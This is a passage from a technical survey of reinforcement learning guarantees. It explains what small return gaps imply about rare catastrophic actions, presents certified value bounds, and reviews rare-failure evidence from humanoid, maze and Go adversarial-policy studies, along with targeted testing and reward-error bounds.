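Plain gradients can also vanish far from the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H+2 states with a reward only at the far end and an effective horizon of H+1. When H = 1,000 and the policy picks the right action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, but the loss is at least 125. A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good unless D is known to be moderate.

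Once the policy class is restricted and the learner works from samples, D returns for natural policy gradient too. Up to constants, and with two actions, its loss after N steps is at most

√((κ × ε_stat + D × ε_approx)/(1−γ)³) + 1/((1−γ)√N)

Here ε_stat is the extra squared error due to limited data, and ε_approx is the average squared error of the best function available. The factor κ depends on the features that describe states and actions. A suitable starting distribution can keep κ moderate without any knowledge of the optimal policy, but keeping D small requires that knowledge. At γ = 0.99, with D = 1 and ε_approx = 0.01, the first term is already 100, which equals V_max.

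Training a language model usually starts from prompts, so half-written answers, which are also states, have no weight in μ, and D is infinite. A sharper version of the first inequality replaces D/(1−γ) with the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy and the current policy's. This ratio can be finite, but is about 10³⁰ if the current policy gives each of 100 successive optimal words a probability of one half.

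### Verified bounds in one and two dimensions

Researchers have certified neural value functions for small control problems with known dynamics. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a differential equation whose residual can again be computed from V̂ alone. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers controllers that bring a system to rest at the lowest total undiscounted cost.

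Liu's condition is that, at every state in a region, the residual is at most a fraction η of the cost of being in that state. As the system moves, V̂ falls at the rate costs accrue, apart from the residual. Summing these changes along the path shows that V̂ is within a fraction η of V*, and that the controller's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction 2η/(1−η). A fixed limit on the residual would not be enough. In one of Liu's examples, the residual stays below an arbitrarily small limit, but its sum along the path is infinite because the system approaches rest without reaching it.

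The test problem is a pendulum with two state variables, each between −1 and 1, and a network with 400 hidden units. The verification program α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over whole regions instead of at sampled points. In about two minutes on one GPU, it proved that the condition holds with η = 0.00022. The controller's cost is therefore at most 0.044% above the optimum from every state in the certified region, including states never visited in training. The region must consist of all states where V̂ is below some level, and must not touch the edge of the square. The theorem also assumes that the control enters the known dynamics linearly and has a quadratic cost. Doubling the network's size reduced η to 0.00014 but made verification take five times as long, and Liu describes higher dimensions as still challenging.

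Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a discretised equation with a fixed time limit. The value error is at most the mismatch with the final cost, plus the time limit times the largest residual, plus an allowance for paths that leave the region. They verified this bound with interval arithmetic for a one-dimensional problem and a function with 25 parameters. The certified bound was 0.000069, about eight times their verified upper bound on the true error.

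The same paper reports a problem with 1,024 state variables, where the network's relative error was about 0.06%. This error was measured at sampled points, so it does not guarantee a bound elsewhere. Kim and colleagues chose the optimal value function and then worked out the costs that make it optimal, so they could compare the network with an exact answer. The network's structure also matched the problem, in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours. In a version with 256 variables, removing the terms for neighbouring pairs raised the error to 29%. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) similarly builds reinforcement learning test problems around known optimal values, so that researchers can measure an algorithm's distance to the optimum as well as compare algorithms with each other.

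## What a small return gap rules out and what it leaves open

A return gap summarizes everything a policy does in one number, but safety often depends on a single action in a single state. The loss identity from earlier sections (the performance difference lemma) connects the two by splitting the gap into the loss from each of the policy's mistakes.

The example in this section is a controller that runs a chemical reactor, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each step with the reactor intact earns a reward of 1, so the optimal value is 100. One valve setting destroys the reactor, and the reward is 0 at that step and every step after. Every other setting keeps the reactor intact. The destructive setting has an action gap of 100 − 0 = 100, the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1, and the other settings have a gap of 0.

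### The performance difference lemma

Number the steps from 0, and let g_t be the action gap of whatever action the policy takes at step t. By the definition of Q*, the value Q*(s_t,a_t) is the expected reward at step t plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. On average over the policy's runs, then,

E[g_t] = E[V*(s_t)] − E[r_t] − γE[V*(s_{t+1})]

Multiply this by γ^t and add up the steps from 0 to T. The last term at each step cancels the first term at the next, so only the two ends of the sum remain:

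E[g₀ + γg₁ + … + γ^T g_T] = V*(s₀) − E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^T r_T] − γ^{T+1} E[V*(s_{T+1})]

As T grows, the final term shrinks to zero because V* never exceeds 100, and the expected rewards add up to V^π(s₀). The result is

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) give this proof in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved a general version that compares any two policies in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work.

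If the controller uses the destructive setting with probability 1% at step 0 and never afterwards, the expected value of g₀ is 1 and all later terms are zero. The lemma gives a return gap of 1, which matches the direct calculation, 100 − 0.99 × 100.

No action gap is negative, so good decisions elsewhere cannot offset a mistake. The derivation holds for any policy, including random and time-dependent ones, however it was trained. But the sum runs only over the policy's own path, and it discounts a mistake at step t by γ^t.

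### The chance of a disaster by a given step

Suppose the return gap is at most ε, and let p_t be the probability that the policy takes an action with a gap of at least δ at step t. Dropping all other actions from the sum can only make it smaller, so

ε ≥ δ(p₀ + γp₁ + … + γ^T p_T) ≥ δγ^T (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_T)

The chance that such an action occurs at least once by step T is no more than the sum of the p_t. It is therefore at most

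ε/(δγ^T)

For the reactor, δ is 100. The table gives the limit on the chance of destruction for return gaps of 1% and 0.1% of V_max.

| By step | Return gap 1 | Return gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 200 | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 300 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 459 | no limit | 10% |
| 688 | no limit | no limit |

A return gap of 1 stops being informative after less than eight minutes if a step lasts one second, and after about fifteen months if a step lasts a day. Making the gap ten times smaller extends this period by only 229 steps, because the limit grows exponentially with time.

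A better proof could not improve the numbers in the table, because a controller with a clock can reach them. It can run the reactor perfectly until step T and then destroy it with exactly the probability listed. At step 459 it can destroy the reactor with certainty, and its return gap is only 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.99.

A small return gap limits the chance of smaller harms less tightly. A setting that shuts the reactor down for ten steps has an action gap of about 9.6. With a return gap of 1, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown may be as high as 10.5% at the first step, and from about step 225 the return gap no longer limits that chance.

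### Near-optimality in every state

The clock-driven controller is near-optimal from the start but not in every state. Just before it destroys the reactor, its return gap is 100. If the gap is instead at most ε from each state, we can apply the lemma with that state as the starting point and keep only the first term. The probability of taking action a in state s is then at most

ε/(V*(s) − Q*(s,a))

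With ε = 1, the controller uses the destructive setting with probability at most 1% in any state, however late. A deterministic policy takes each action with probability 0 or 1, so if it is within 1 of optimal in every state, it never uses that setting and can't destroy the reactor.

The result is weaker for random policies. A controller that uses the destructive setting with probability 1/9,901 at each step has a return gap of 1 from every state with the reactor intact, yet it eventually destroys the reactor, after 9,901 steps on average. Near-optimality in every state still restricts a random policy more than near-optimality from the start does, because the limit of about 2.7% on the chance of destruction in the first 100 steps applies again to each later block of 100 steps. The chance of destruction within 1,000 steps is therefore at most 24%, and for this controller it is 9.6%.

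Many controllers choose from a continuous range, such as valve openings between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues point out that action gaps then usually vanish, because settings very close to the best one are almost as good. They instead assume that an action at distance d from the nearest optimal action has a gap of at least g × d^p. A deterministic policy within ε of optimal in every state then stays within (ε/g)^{1/p} of an optimal action. With p = 2, g = 100 and ε = 1, the valve opening is off by at most 0.1. With g = 1, the limit is 1, the valve's entire range. Their bound on the average loss still holds when g is close to zero in a small share of states, but the policy's actions in those states can be far from any optimal action.

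### Rare states

Suppose one episode in 10,000 starts with a power failure, and the controller always reacts with the destructive setting. This adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the average return gap, which is 0.01% of V_max. A power failure later in the episode adds even less.

A controller that errs at random, with probability 1 in 10,000 at the first step of every episode, has the same return gap of 0.01, so the average return cannot be used to tell the two controllers apart. But if power failures begin to affect one episode in ten, whether by chance or because somebody causes them, the first controller's gap rises to 10 while the second's stays at 0.01.

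Testing may miss the problem too, because there is a 37% chance that no power failure occurs in 10,000 test episodes. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 episodes. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained agents develop such failures.

*Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a rarely visited state to prove how much data a learner needs. An episode visits this state with probability ε/ρ, and a wrong action there is worth at least ρ/2 less than the best action, so always choosing wrongly can add as little as ε/2 to the return gap. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the state occurs once in 100 episodes and the mistake adds only 0.0005. A learner that aims for a return gap of ε can therefore ignore the state. Identifying the right action takes on the order of 1/ρ² = 100 visits, or about 10,000 episodes, apart from constant factors.

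Training can also make a state rare. In an example by Kakade and Langford, a policy trained by gradient ascent initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often and learns less there. The share of time it spends in the second state drops as low as one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time.

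The return gap on this plateau is not small, even though the gradient can be tiny. The gradient depends on improvements over the current policy's own values, averaged over the states that policy visits. The lemma measures gaps against V* instead. If the neglected state offers a much better return, the action that keeps the system away from it already has a gap, and the policy takes that action all the time. A power failure, by contrast, is rare under every policy, so no earlier action has a gap that would expose the mistake.

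### Harms that come late

The clock-driven controller takes an action with a large gap at a late step. An action can also have a small gap to begin with, because its harm comes long after it is taken.

Suppose the controller can carry out maintenance at step 0 by giving up that step's reward. Without maintenance, the reactor fails permanently at step 459, whatever the controller does in between. The return is 99 with maintenance and about 99.01 without it, because the rewards lost from step 459 onwards total only 0.99 when discounted to step 0. The optimal policy therefore skips maintenance and loses the reactor, so even a return gap of zero in every state does not guarantee that the reactor survives.

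The result depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999, skipping maintenance loses about 632 of a possible 1,000, while maintenance still reduces the return by only 1. Up to about step 6,900, a return gap of 1 also limits the chance of a disaster that forfeits the full 1,000. Achieving the same gap is harder when values are ten times larger, because the bounds in the earlier sections grow with the horizon.

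This is why Singh and Yee warned, when they presented their theorem in 1994, that "small losses" need not mean "near success". In their example, the only objective is to reach a goal, and a small enough discount factor makes reaching it and never reaching it almost equally valuable at the start.

At γ = 0.99, a policy can have a small return gap even if it never reaches a goal a few hundred steps away. For example, if the goal is 459 steps away and gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, the optimal return is about 0.99, so a policy that never arrives has a return gap below 1. Singh and Yee advise choosing the rewards and the discount factor carefully, so that small numerical errors do not stop a learner from meeting the criteria that matter.

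### Dangerous actions with no gap

When the action gap is zero, the limit ε/(δγ^T) is infinite, so a small return gap does not constrain the action. This can happen when the reward leaves out a harm, such as a toxic release when the reward counts only output. But a dangerous action can also have no gap when the reward is correct.

Suppose that opening a relief valve earns the full reward, but the controller must close it at the next step or lose the reactor. Opening the valve has a gap of 0, because Q* is the return when all later actions are optimal. Leaving it open at the next step has a gap of 100. An optimal policy may therefore open and close the valve repeatedly, even though a single wrong action at every other step would destroy the reactor. The lemma attributes the whole loss to the action taken when the controller could last have prevented it, and none to the earlier actions that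 created the danger.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a small example to argue that safety is a property of policies and can't be defined by a list of safe states and actions. Two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state. One keeps an 80% chance of being able to return to the start, while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. The action they share is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

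Once the reactor is destroyed, V* is 0 and no policy can do better than any other, so the return gap from that point is zero whatever action is taken. This matters for guarantees that describe a learner's behaviour only in the long run. A learner is asymptotically optimal if its return gap, measured from wherever it is, tends to zero over time. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that in an environment with traps, meaning bad states with no way out, every policy meets this standard once it has fallen into one.

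Meeting this standard can even lead a learner into the trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, assuming that near-maximal rewards cannot continue forever, that strongly asymptotically optimal agents have to keep trying everything, so each one either ends up destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. A return gap measured from the original starting state does include the loss from falling into the trap, discounted for each step before the fall.

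### Two near-optimal policies that visit different states

Suppose the reactor can draw from either of two tanks, A and B. Drawing from A earns a reward of 1 per step, and drawing from B earns 0.99. A controller that always uses A is optimal, and one that always uses B has a return gap of 0.01 × 100 = 1. After the first step, the two controllers visit no states in common.

Inspecting the states that the first controller visits therefore gives no information about the second, although their returns differ by only 1%. If the two tanks gave the same reward, retraining could switch the controller from one tank to the other without changing the return.

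The return gap does limit such differences if every wrong action loses a lot of return. If each state has a single optimal action and every other action loses at least δ, the chance that a policy departs from the optimal one by step T is again at most ε/(δγ^T). With δ = 50 and ε = 1, that is 2% at the first step. But using tank B for one step loses only 0.01, so the formula gives 100, which places no limit on a probability, and the controller can use B at every step without exceeding ε.

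The return gap also doesn't restrict what the second controller does with tank A. The controller could use the destructive setting whenever it runs from A, and its return gap from the usual start would still be exactly 1. If tank B ran dry and an operator switched to A, such a controller would destroy the reactor immediately.

### Why bounded rewards cannot express "never"

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no mistake can reduce the discounted return by more than 100. A small enough chance of disaster is therefore always worth taking for some other benefit, even under an exactly optimal policy.

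In one version of the reactor, a safe mode earns 0.9 per step, and a fast mode earns 1 but destroys the reactor with probability p at each step. The safe mode has a value of 90 and the fast mode 1/(0.01 + 0.99p), so the fast mode is better whenever p is below 1 in 891. If p is 1 in 1,000, the optimal policy runs fast and destroys the reactor after 1,000 steps on average. This policy has a return gap of zero, even though it is certain to destroy the reactor eventually.

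In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that a learner can recover from every error. Bounding the rewards is one way to make this assumption, because it caps the expected loss from any single action. Their model removes the cap. The learner can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. For some reward functions and widely scattered inputs, committing in the first round regardless of the input has an infinite expected loss.

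If losses were unbounded, a finite return gap would rule out that commitment completely. The difficulty would then be in learning, because a learner cannot find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them. A learner facing two unfamiliar actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, can only guess which is which.

Over many steps, it also matters whether a guarantee concerns the average mistake or the total risk. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines the usual goal of sublinear regret, which requires the average loss per step to tend to zero as the number of steps T grows. This permits any number of serious mistakes, as long as they become rare enough relative to T.

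For example, if the chance of catastrophe at each of T steps is 1/√T, a longer run has a lower risk per step but is less likely to finish without a catastrophe. With 100 steps, the risk is 10% per step and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 steps, the risk per step drops to 1%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

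Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards, and aim for the total risk to tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets the same goal. Both also have to deal with the fact that we can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how probable it was. For example, a controller that has run for 100 steps without an accident may have had a risk of zero or of 2.7%. A return gap can't be observed directly either.

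### The strongest case that return gaps are informative

A small return gap is strong evidence against harms that the reward counts in full and that would happen early. The lemma is an exact equality, so the loss from such harms must appear in the gap. If the reactor controller's gap is 0.01, the chance of destruction is at most 0.01% at the first step and 1% by step 459. These bounds hold for every policy with that gap, and applying them doesn't require understanding the network that implements the policy.

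The limit also applies if the controller destroys the reactor gradually. Suppose wear lowers the reactor's remaining value a little at each step, so that no single action has a large gap. If the reactor earns nothing from step T onwards, the controller still loses 100γ^T compared with normal operation, which earns the maximum reward at every step. The chance of this outcome is therefore at most ε/(100γ^T), the same as for a single fatal mistake. The argument would be weaker if a controller could earn more than the normal reward while wearing the reactor out.

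*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a result of this type for a training problem designed for safety. A rule intervenes when an action looks too dangerous compared with a backup policy, and the learner receives a penalty of 1 for triggering it. If the learned policy is within ε of optimal in this problem, its expected discounted safety cost is at most the sum of an estimate of that cost for the backup policy, an allowance for the rule's tolerance and errors, and ε. A return gap of 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.01 to the safety cost, whatever the horizon, and a larger penalty would reduce this addition.

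For greedy policies, an accurate value function can give a much stronger guarantee than the return gap it implies. As shown earlier, if V̂ is within e of V* in every state, the greedy action has a gap of at most 2γe. At γ = 0.99, any worst-case error below 50.5 therefore ensures that the controller never chooses the destructive setting. The classical bound on the return gap becomes vacuous at much smaller errors. It guarantees a return gap of at most 1 in every state only if the error is at most about 0.005.

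This guarantee covers only single actions. With an error of 1, the greedy policy may take actions with gaps of up to 1.98, and 50 of these in a row can lower the reactor's remaining value from 100 to 0. The return gap is then about 78, so the problem would show up in a measured return but not in a check on individual actions.

The guarantee also requires the error limit to hold in every state, including during a power failure, which the average error on training data doesn't establish. A small average return gap is easier to obtain, but what it rules out depends on the loss from a disaster, the number of steps and the number of episodes. With a gap of 0.01, a million episodes of the reactor may still include 100 that end in destruction at the first step.

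## Agents with high average return that fail in rare states

Researchers have found rare failures in agents trained to control simulated robots, navigate mazes and play Go. Failures of this kind barely lower the average return.

### Failures that ordinary tests miss

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand without falling. Each episode starts from a random standing pose and counts as a catastrophic failure if the head drops below a fixed height. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median of the five agents they evaluated fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

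Even if every fall reduced the return to zero, falls would add at most 0.0009% of V_max to the average return gap. A tester who runs 10,000 random episodes has a 91% chance of seeing no falls. With 300,000 episodes, as many as in training, the chance is still 6.5%.

A fall adds to the return gap only if another policy would have prevented it, and falls from some starting poses may be unavoidable. But the five agents' failure rates ranged from one in 60,000 to one in 180,000, so a better policy could have avoided about two-thirds of the worst agent's falls.

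A test can miss failures that make an agent harmful overall. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes an accident every 50 million miles on average therefore does more harm than good, yet it has an 82% chance of completing a 10-million-mile test without one.

An agent can fail in states that don't look difficult. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes about as well as humans on average. A search over maze layouts found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures. A second agent is therefore a poor check on the first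 if both may fail in the same mazes.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations.

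Against a fixed opponent, Go is an MDP whose transition probabilities include the opponent's moves. Self-play trains KataGo on the positions that arise between two copies of itself. A different opponent changes these probabilities and may lead the game into positions that self-play rarely produces.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When planning ahead, the adversary could predict KataGo's replies by querying its network, but it could not read the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

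A new adversary, trained against the patched version with about 14% of KataGo's computation, exploits a different weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The adversary won over 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs can still beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly except against programs with this weakness.

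In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. If the ring could no longer be saved by then, the value error was nearly 1 on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win).

Searching further ahead helped KataGo only somewhat. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move, and 72% of another 50 when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

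Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Their experiments show that rarity offers little protection when an opponent can deliberately create these positions, though they do not measure how often the positions occur in ordinary games.

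### Attempts to repair the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps per move by using a slightly different ring.

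Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they trained a program and its adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the program's training games against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

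| Program under attack | Attack | Program's search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
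| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new kind of mistake called the "two-stone gift", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Training this attack took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, the elongated-ring attack won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The other attack on that program still worked at 65,536 steps, and training it took about a quarter of the computation used to train the program.

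Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 steps to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. In self-play, the opponent shares the program's strengths and its way of judging positions, so the program may have little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

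To a human player, the rings differ only in minor ways and are about equally easy to defend against. The repaired networks applied what they had learned to other rings less reliably than a human would. Adding dangerous positions to the training data improves coverage of those positions, but similar ones can remain dangerous.

### Why safer policies may learn less about danger

As in Kakade and Langford's two-state example, an agent that learns from its own experience collects less data about the states it learns to avoid. Suppose training keeps only the latest million steps. If the policy enters a dangerous state once every 1,000 steps, the stored data contain about 1,000 examples of it. If the policy improves and enters the state only once every 100,000 steps, about 10 examples remain, and the standard error of an average over them is ten times as large. The learner may then underestimate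 the danger and start entering the state again.

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox and contrasts it with learning to reach a rare reward, where success produces more examples of the reward and makes further progress easier.

Their analysis concerns an estimate of how soon a policy will violate a safety constraint. Let N be the number of steps until the first violation. The danger of a state is the expected value of γ^N, which is 1 if the state itself violates the constraint and close to 0 if a violation is far away. Suppose that the learner estimates this number by averaging over K simulated runs, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of N. The expected error, as a share of the true value, is then at most

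|ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, a policy with μ = 100 and σ = 50 has a bound of 74%. For a safer policy with μ = 300 and σ = 150, the bound is about 46 times the true value.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy has a larger σ in states far from a violation, which raises the bound. But a larger upper bound does not imply a larger error. The second term does not shrink as K grows, even though an average over independent runs converges to the true value as the number of runs increases. One of the proof's assumptions is that each step brings the system closer to a violation with probability at least one half, which excludes policies that usually steer away from danger.

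The experiments provide better evidence, from 14 simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. Without a countermeasure, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all tasks near the end of training, but the number of violations per episode still rose sharply at times.

The countermeasure is a second policy, trained to violate the constraint while staying close to the main policy. When more than 95% of recent states are safe, this second policy collects half of the samples. The learner weights each of these samples to correct for the difference between the two policies. In most tasks, this produced about ten times as many violating samples without increasing the total data. In the four tasks where Yang and colleagues compared the danger estimates with the true values, the errors were smaller and centred on zero.

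The second policy reduced violations but left the average return almost unchanged. These benchmarks record violations separately from the reward, so it was impossible to tell from the return which version was safer. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where deliberate violations do no real damage.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether an agent would fail. The final humanoid agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions from the same training run, which had failed more often. Their search draws many possible starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

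| Episodes needed | Driving simulator | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, targeted search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, targeted starts | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. The last two rows give how many episodes it takes for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability. For the humanoid, finding a fall took 77 hours with random starts but 6 minutes with targeted search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

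A simpler search replays the starts that led to failures during training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all the recorded starts and still fell from others, much like the Go programs that resisted only familiar attacks.

#### Estimating a failure rate from difficult cases

Testing mostly difficult starts would exaggerate the failure rate without a correction. Let p(x) be the natural frequency of start x, q(x) its frequency in the test and f(x) the agent's chance of failing from it. Uesato and colleagues count each failure as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The expected result per episode is then

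Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) f(x),

which is the true failure rate. The choice of q affects only the variance of the estimate, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If failure is 100 times as likely from one start as from another, the test should therefore use it 10 times as often, relative to its natural frequency.

Suppose one start in 1,000 is difficult, and the agent fails from 10% of difficult starts and never from the others. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million random episodes, but only 900 if the tester uses only difficult starts.

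This reduction in testing depends on identifying the difficult starts. If the agent also fails every time from another one in 10,000 starts, and the predictor wrongly excludes them, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. Giving every start some chance of selection removes this bias in theory, but a short test will probably still miss these failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate risk in this way, though in their two simulators the targeted estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

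Targeted testing can also help choose a safer agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random tests, 36 of them never fell, so those tests could not rank the 36. Choosing by the targeted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as random testing would be expected to give.

#### Training where the policy does badly

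The same idea can guide training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores states the agent has visited, regularly simulates the current policy from each, and concentrates training on those with the largest estimated performance gap. One test was a racing game in which the car's acceleration fails at random. On one map, ordinary deep Q-learning, which begins every episode at the starting line, reached the goal with probability 0.5. Go-Explore, which restarts from stored states without measuring the policy's performance there, achieved 0.65, and the new method achieved 0.74.

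These agents were far from reliable, so the result supports training in weak states but does not show that such training eliminates rare failures. The method also doesn't know V*, so it estimates the gap using the best result so far from similar states, or the best possible result if it has not tested any similar states. If every policy so far has failed in some region, the estimated gap there is zero. The method would therefore treat a jam that no policy has yet cleared as an unavoidable loss and do little further training on it.

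#### When a search finds nothing

The Go experiments support part of the case for targeted testing. Defending against a known, fixed attack takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Building that collection takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

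An unsuccessful search for weaknesses is also hard to interpret. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new adversary did relatively badly against its target program, so those programs might have seemed robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of the earlier programs, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had become stuck during training, and that the programs they faced were no more robust than the final one.

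## When the reward or the model in the bound is wrong

A Go program trains on a reward that matches its task exactly, because the rules determine who has won. For most tasks, people write the reward function by hand or fit it to human judgements, and the result only approximates what they want. The return gap measures performance under the training reward, so a policy with zero gap is optimal for that reward, whether or not the reward is the intended one.

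### From reward error to return gap

Let r be the intended reward and r̂ the one used in training, and suppose they differ by at most η for every state and action. The returns of any policy under the two rewards then differ by at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1−γ). If a policy π is within ε of optimal for r̂, and π* is optimal for r, then

V^π under r ≥ V^π under r̂ − η/(1−γ)
≥ V^{π*} under r̂ − ε − η/(1−γ)
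≥ V^{π*} under r − ε − 2η/(1−γ)

The first and last lines each switch between the rewards, and the middle one uses the fact that π* cannot beat π by more than ε under r̂. The return gap for the intended reward is therefore at most

ε + 2η/(1−γ)

This holds in every state if the policy is near-optimal for r̂ in every state, and on average if it is near-optimal on average. Singh and Yee's theorem has the same extra term for inaccurate rewards, but this argument applies to any near-optimal policy, whether or not it is greedy.

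With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 2. Suppose two actions have intended rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, but the training reward is 0.50 for both. An optimal policy for the training reward may always take the worse action, which loses 0.02 per step and 2 in total. No smaller term would therefore be valid.

The added term is 2η of V_max at every discount factor, so a long horizon doesn't make the bound vacuous. But the term does weaken the limit on the chance of a disaster. If the reactor controller has a return gap of 1 under the training reward and η is 0.01, its gap under the intended reward may be as large as 3. The limit on the chance of destruction by step 100 then rises from 2.7% to 8.2%.

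Some large reward errors, like some large value errors, cause no loss in performance. Adding 0.3 to every reward changes no decision. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Along a path, each Φ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s), so the return from s changes by exactly −Φ(s) under every policy.

### Why average reward errors do not transfer

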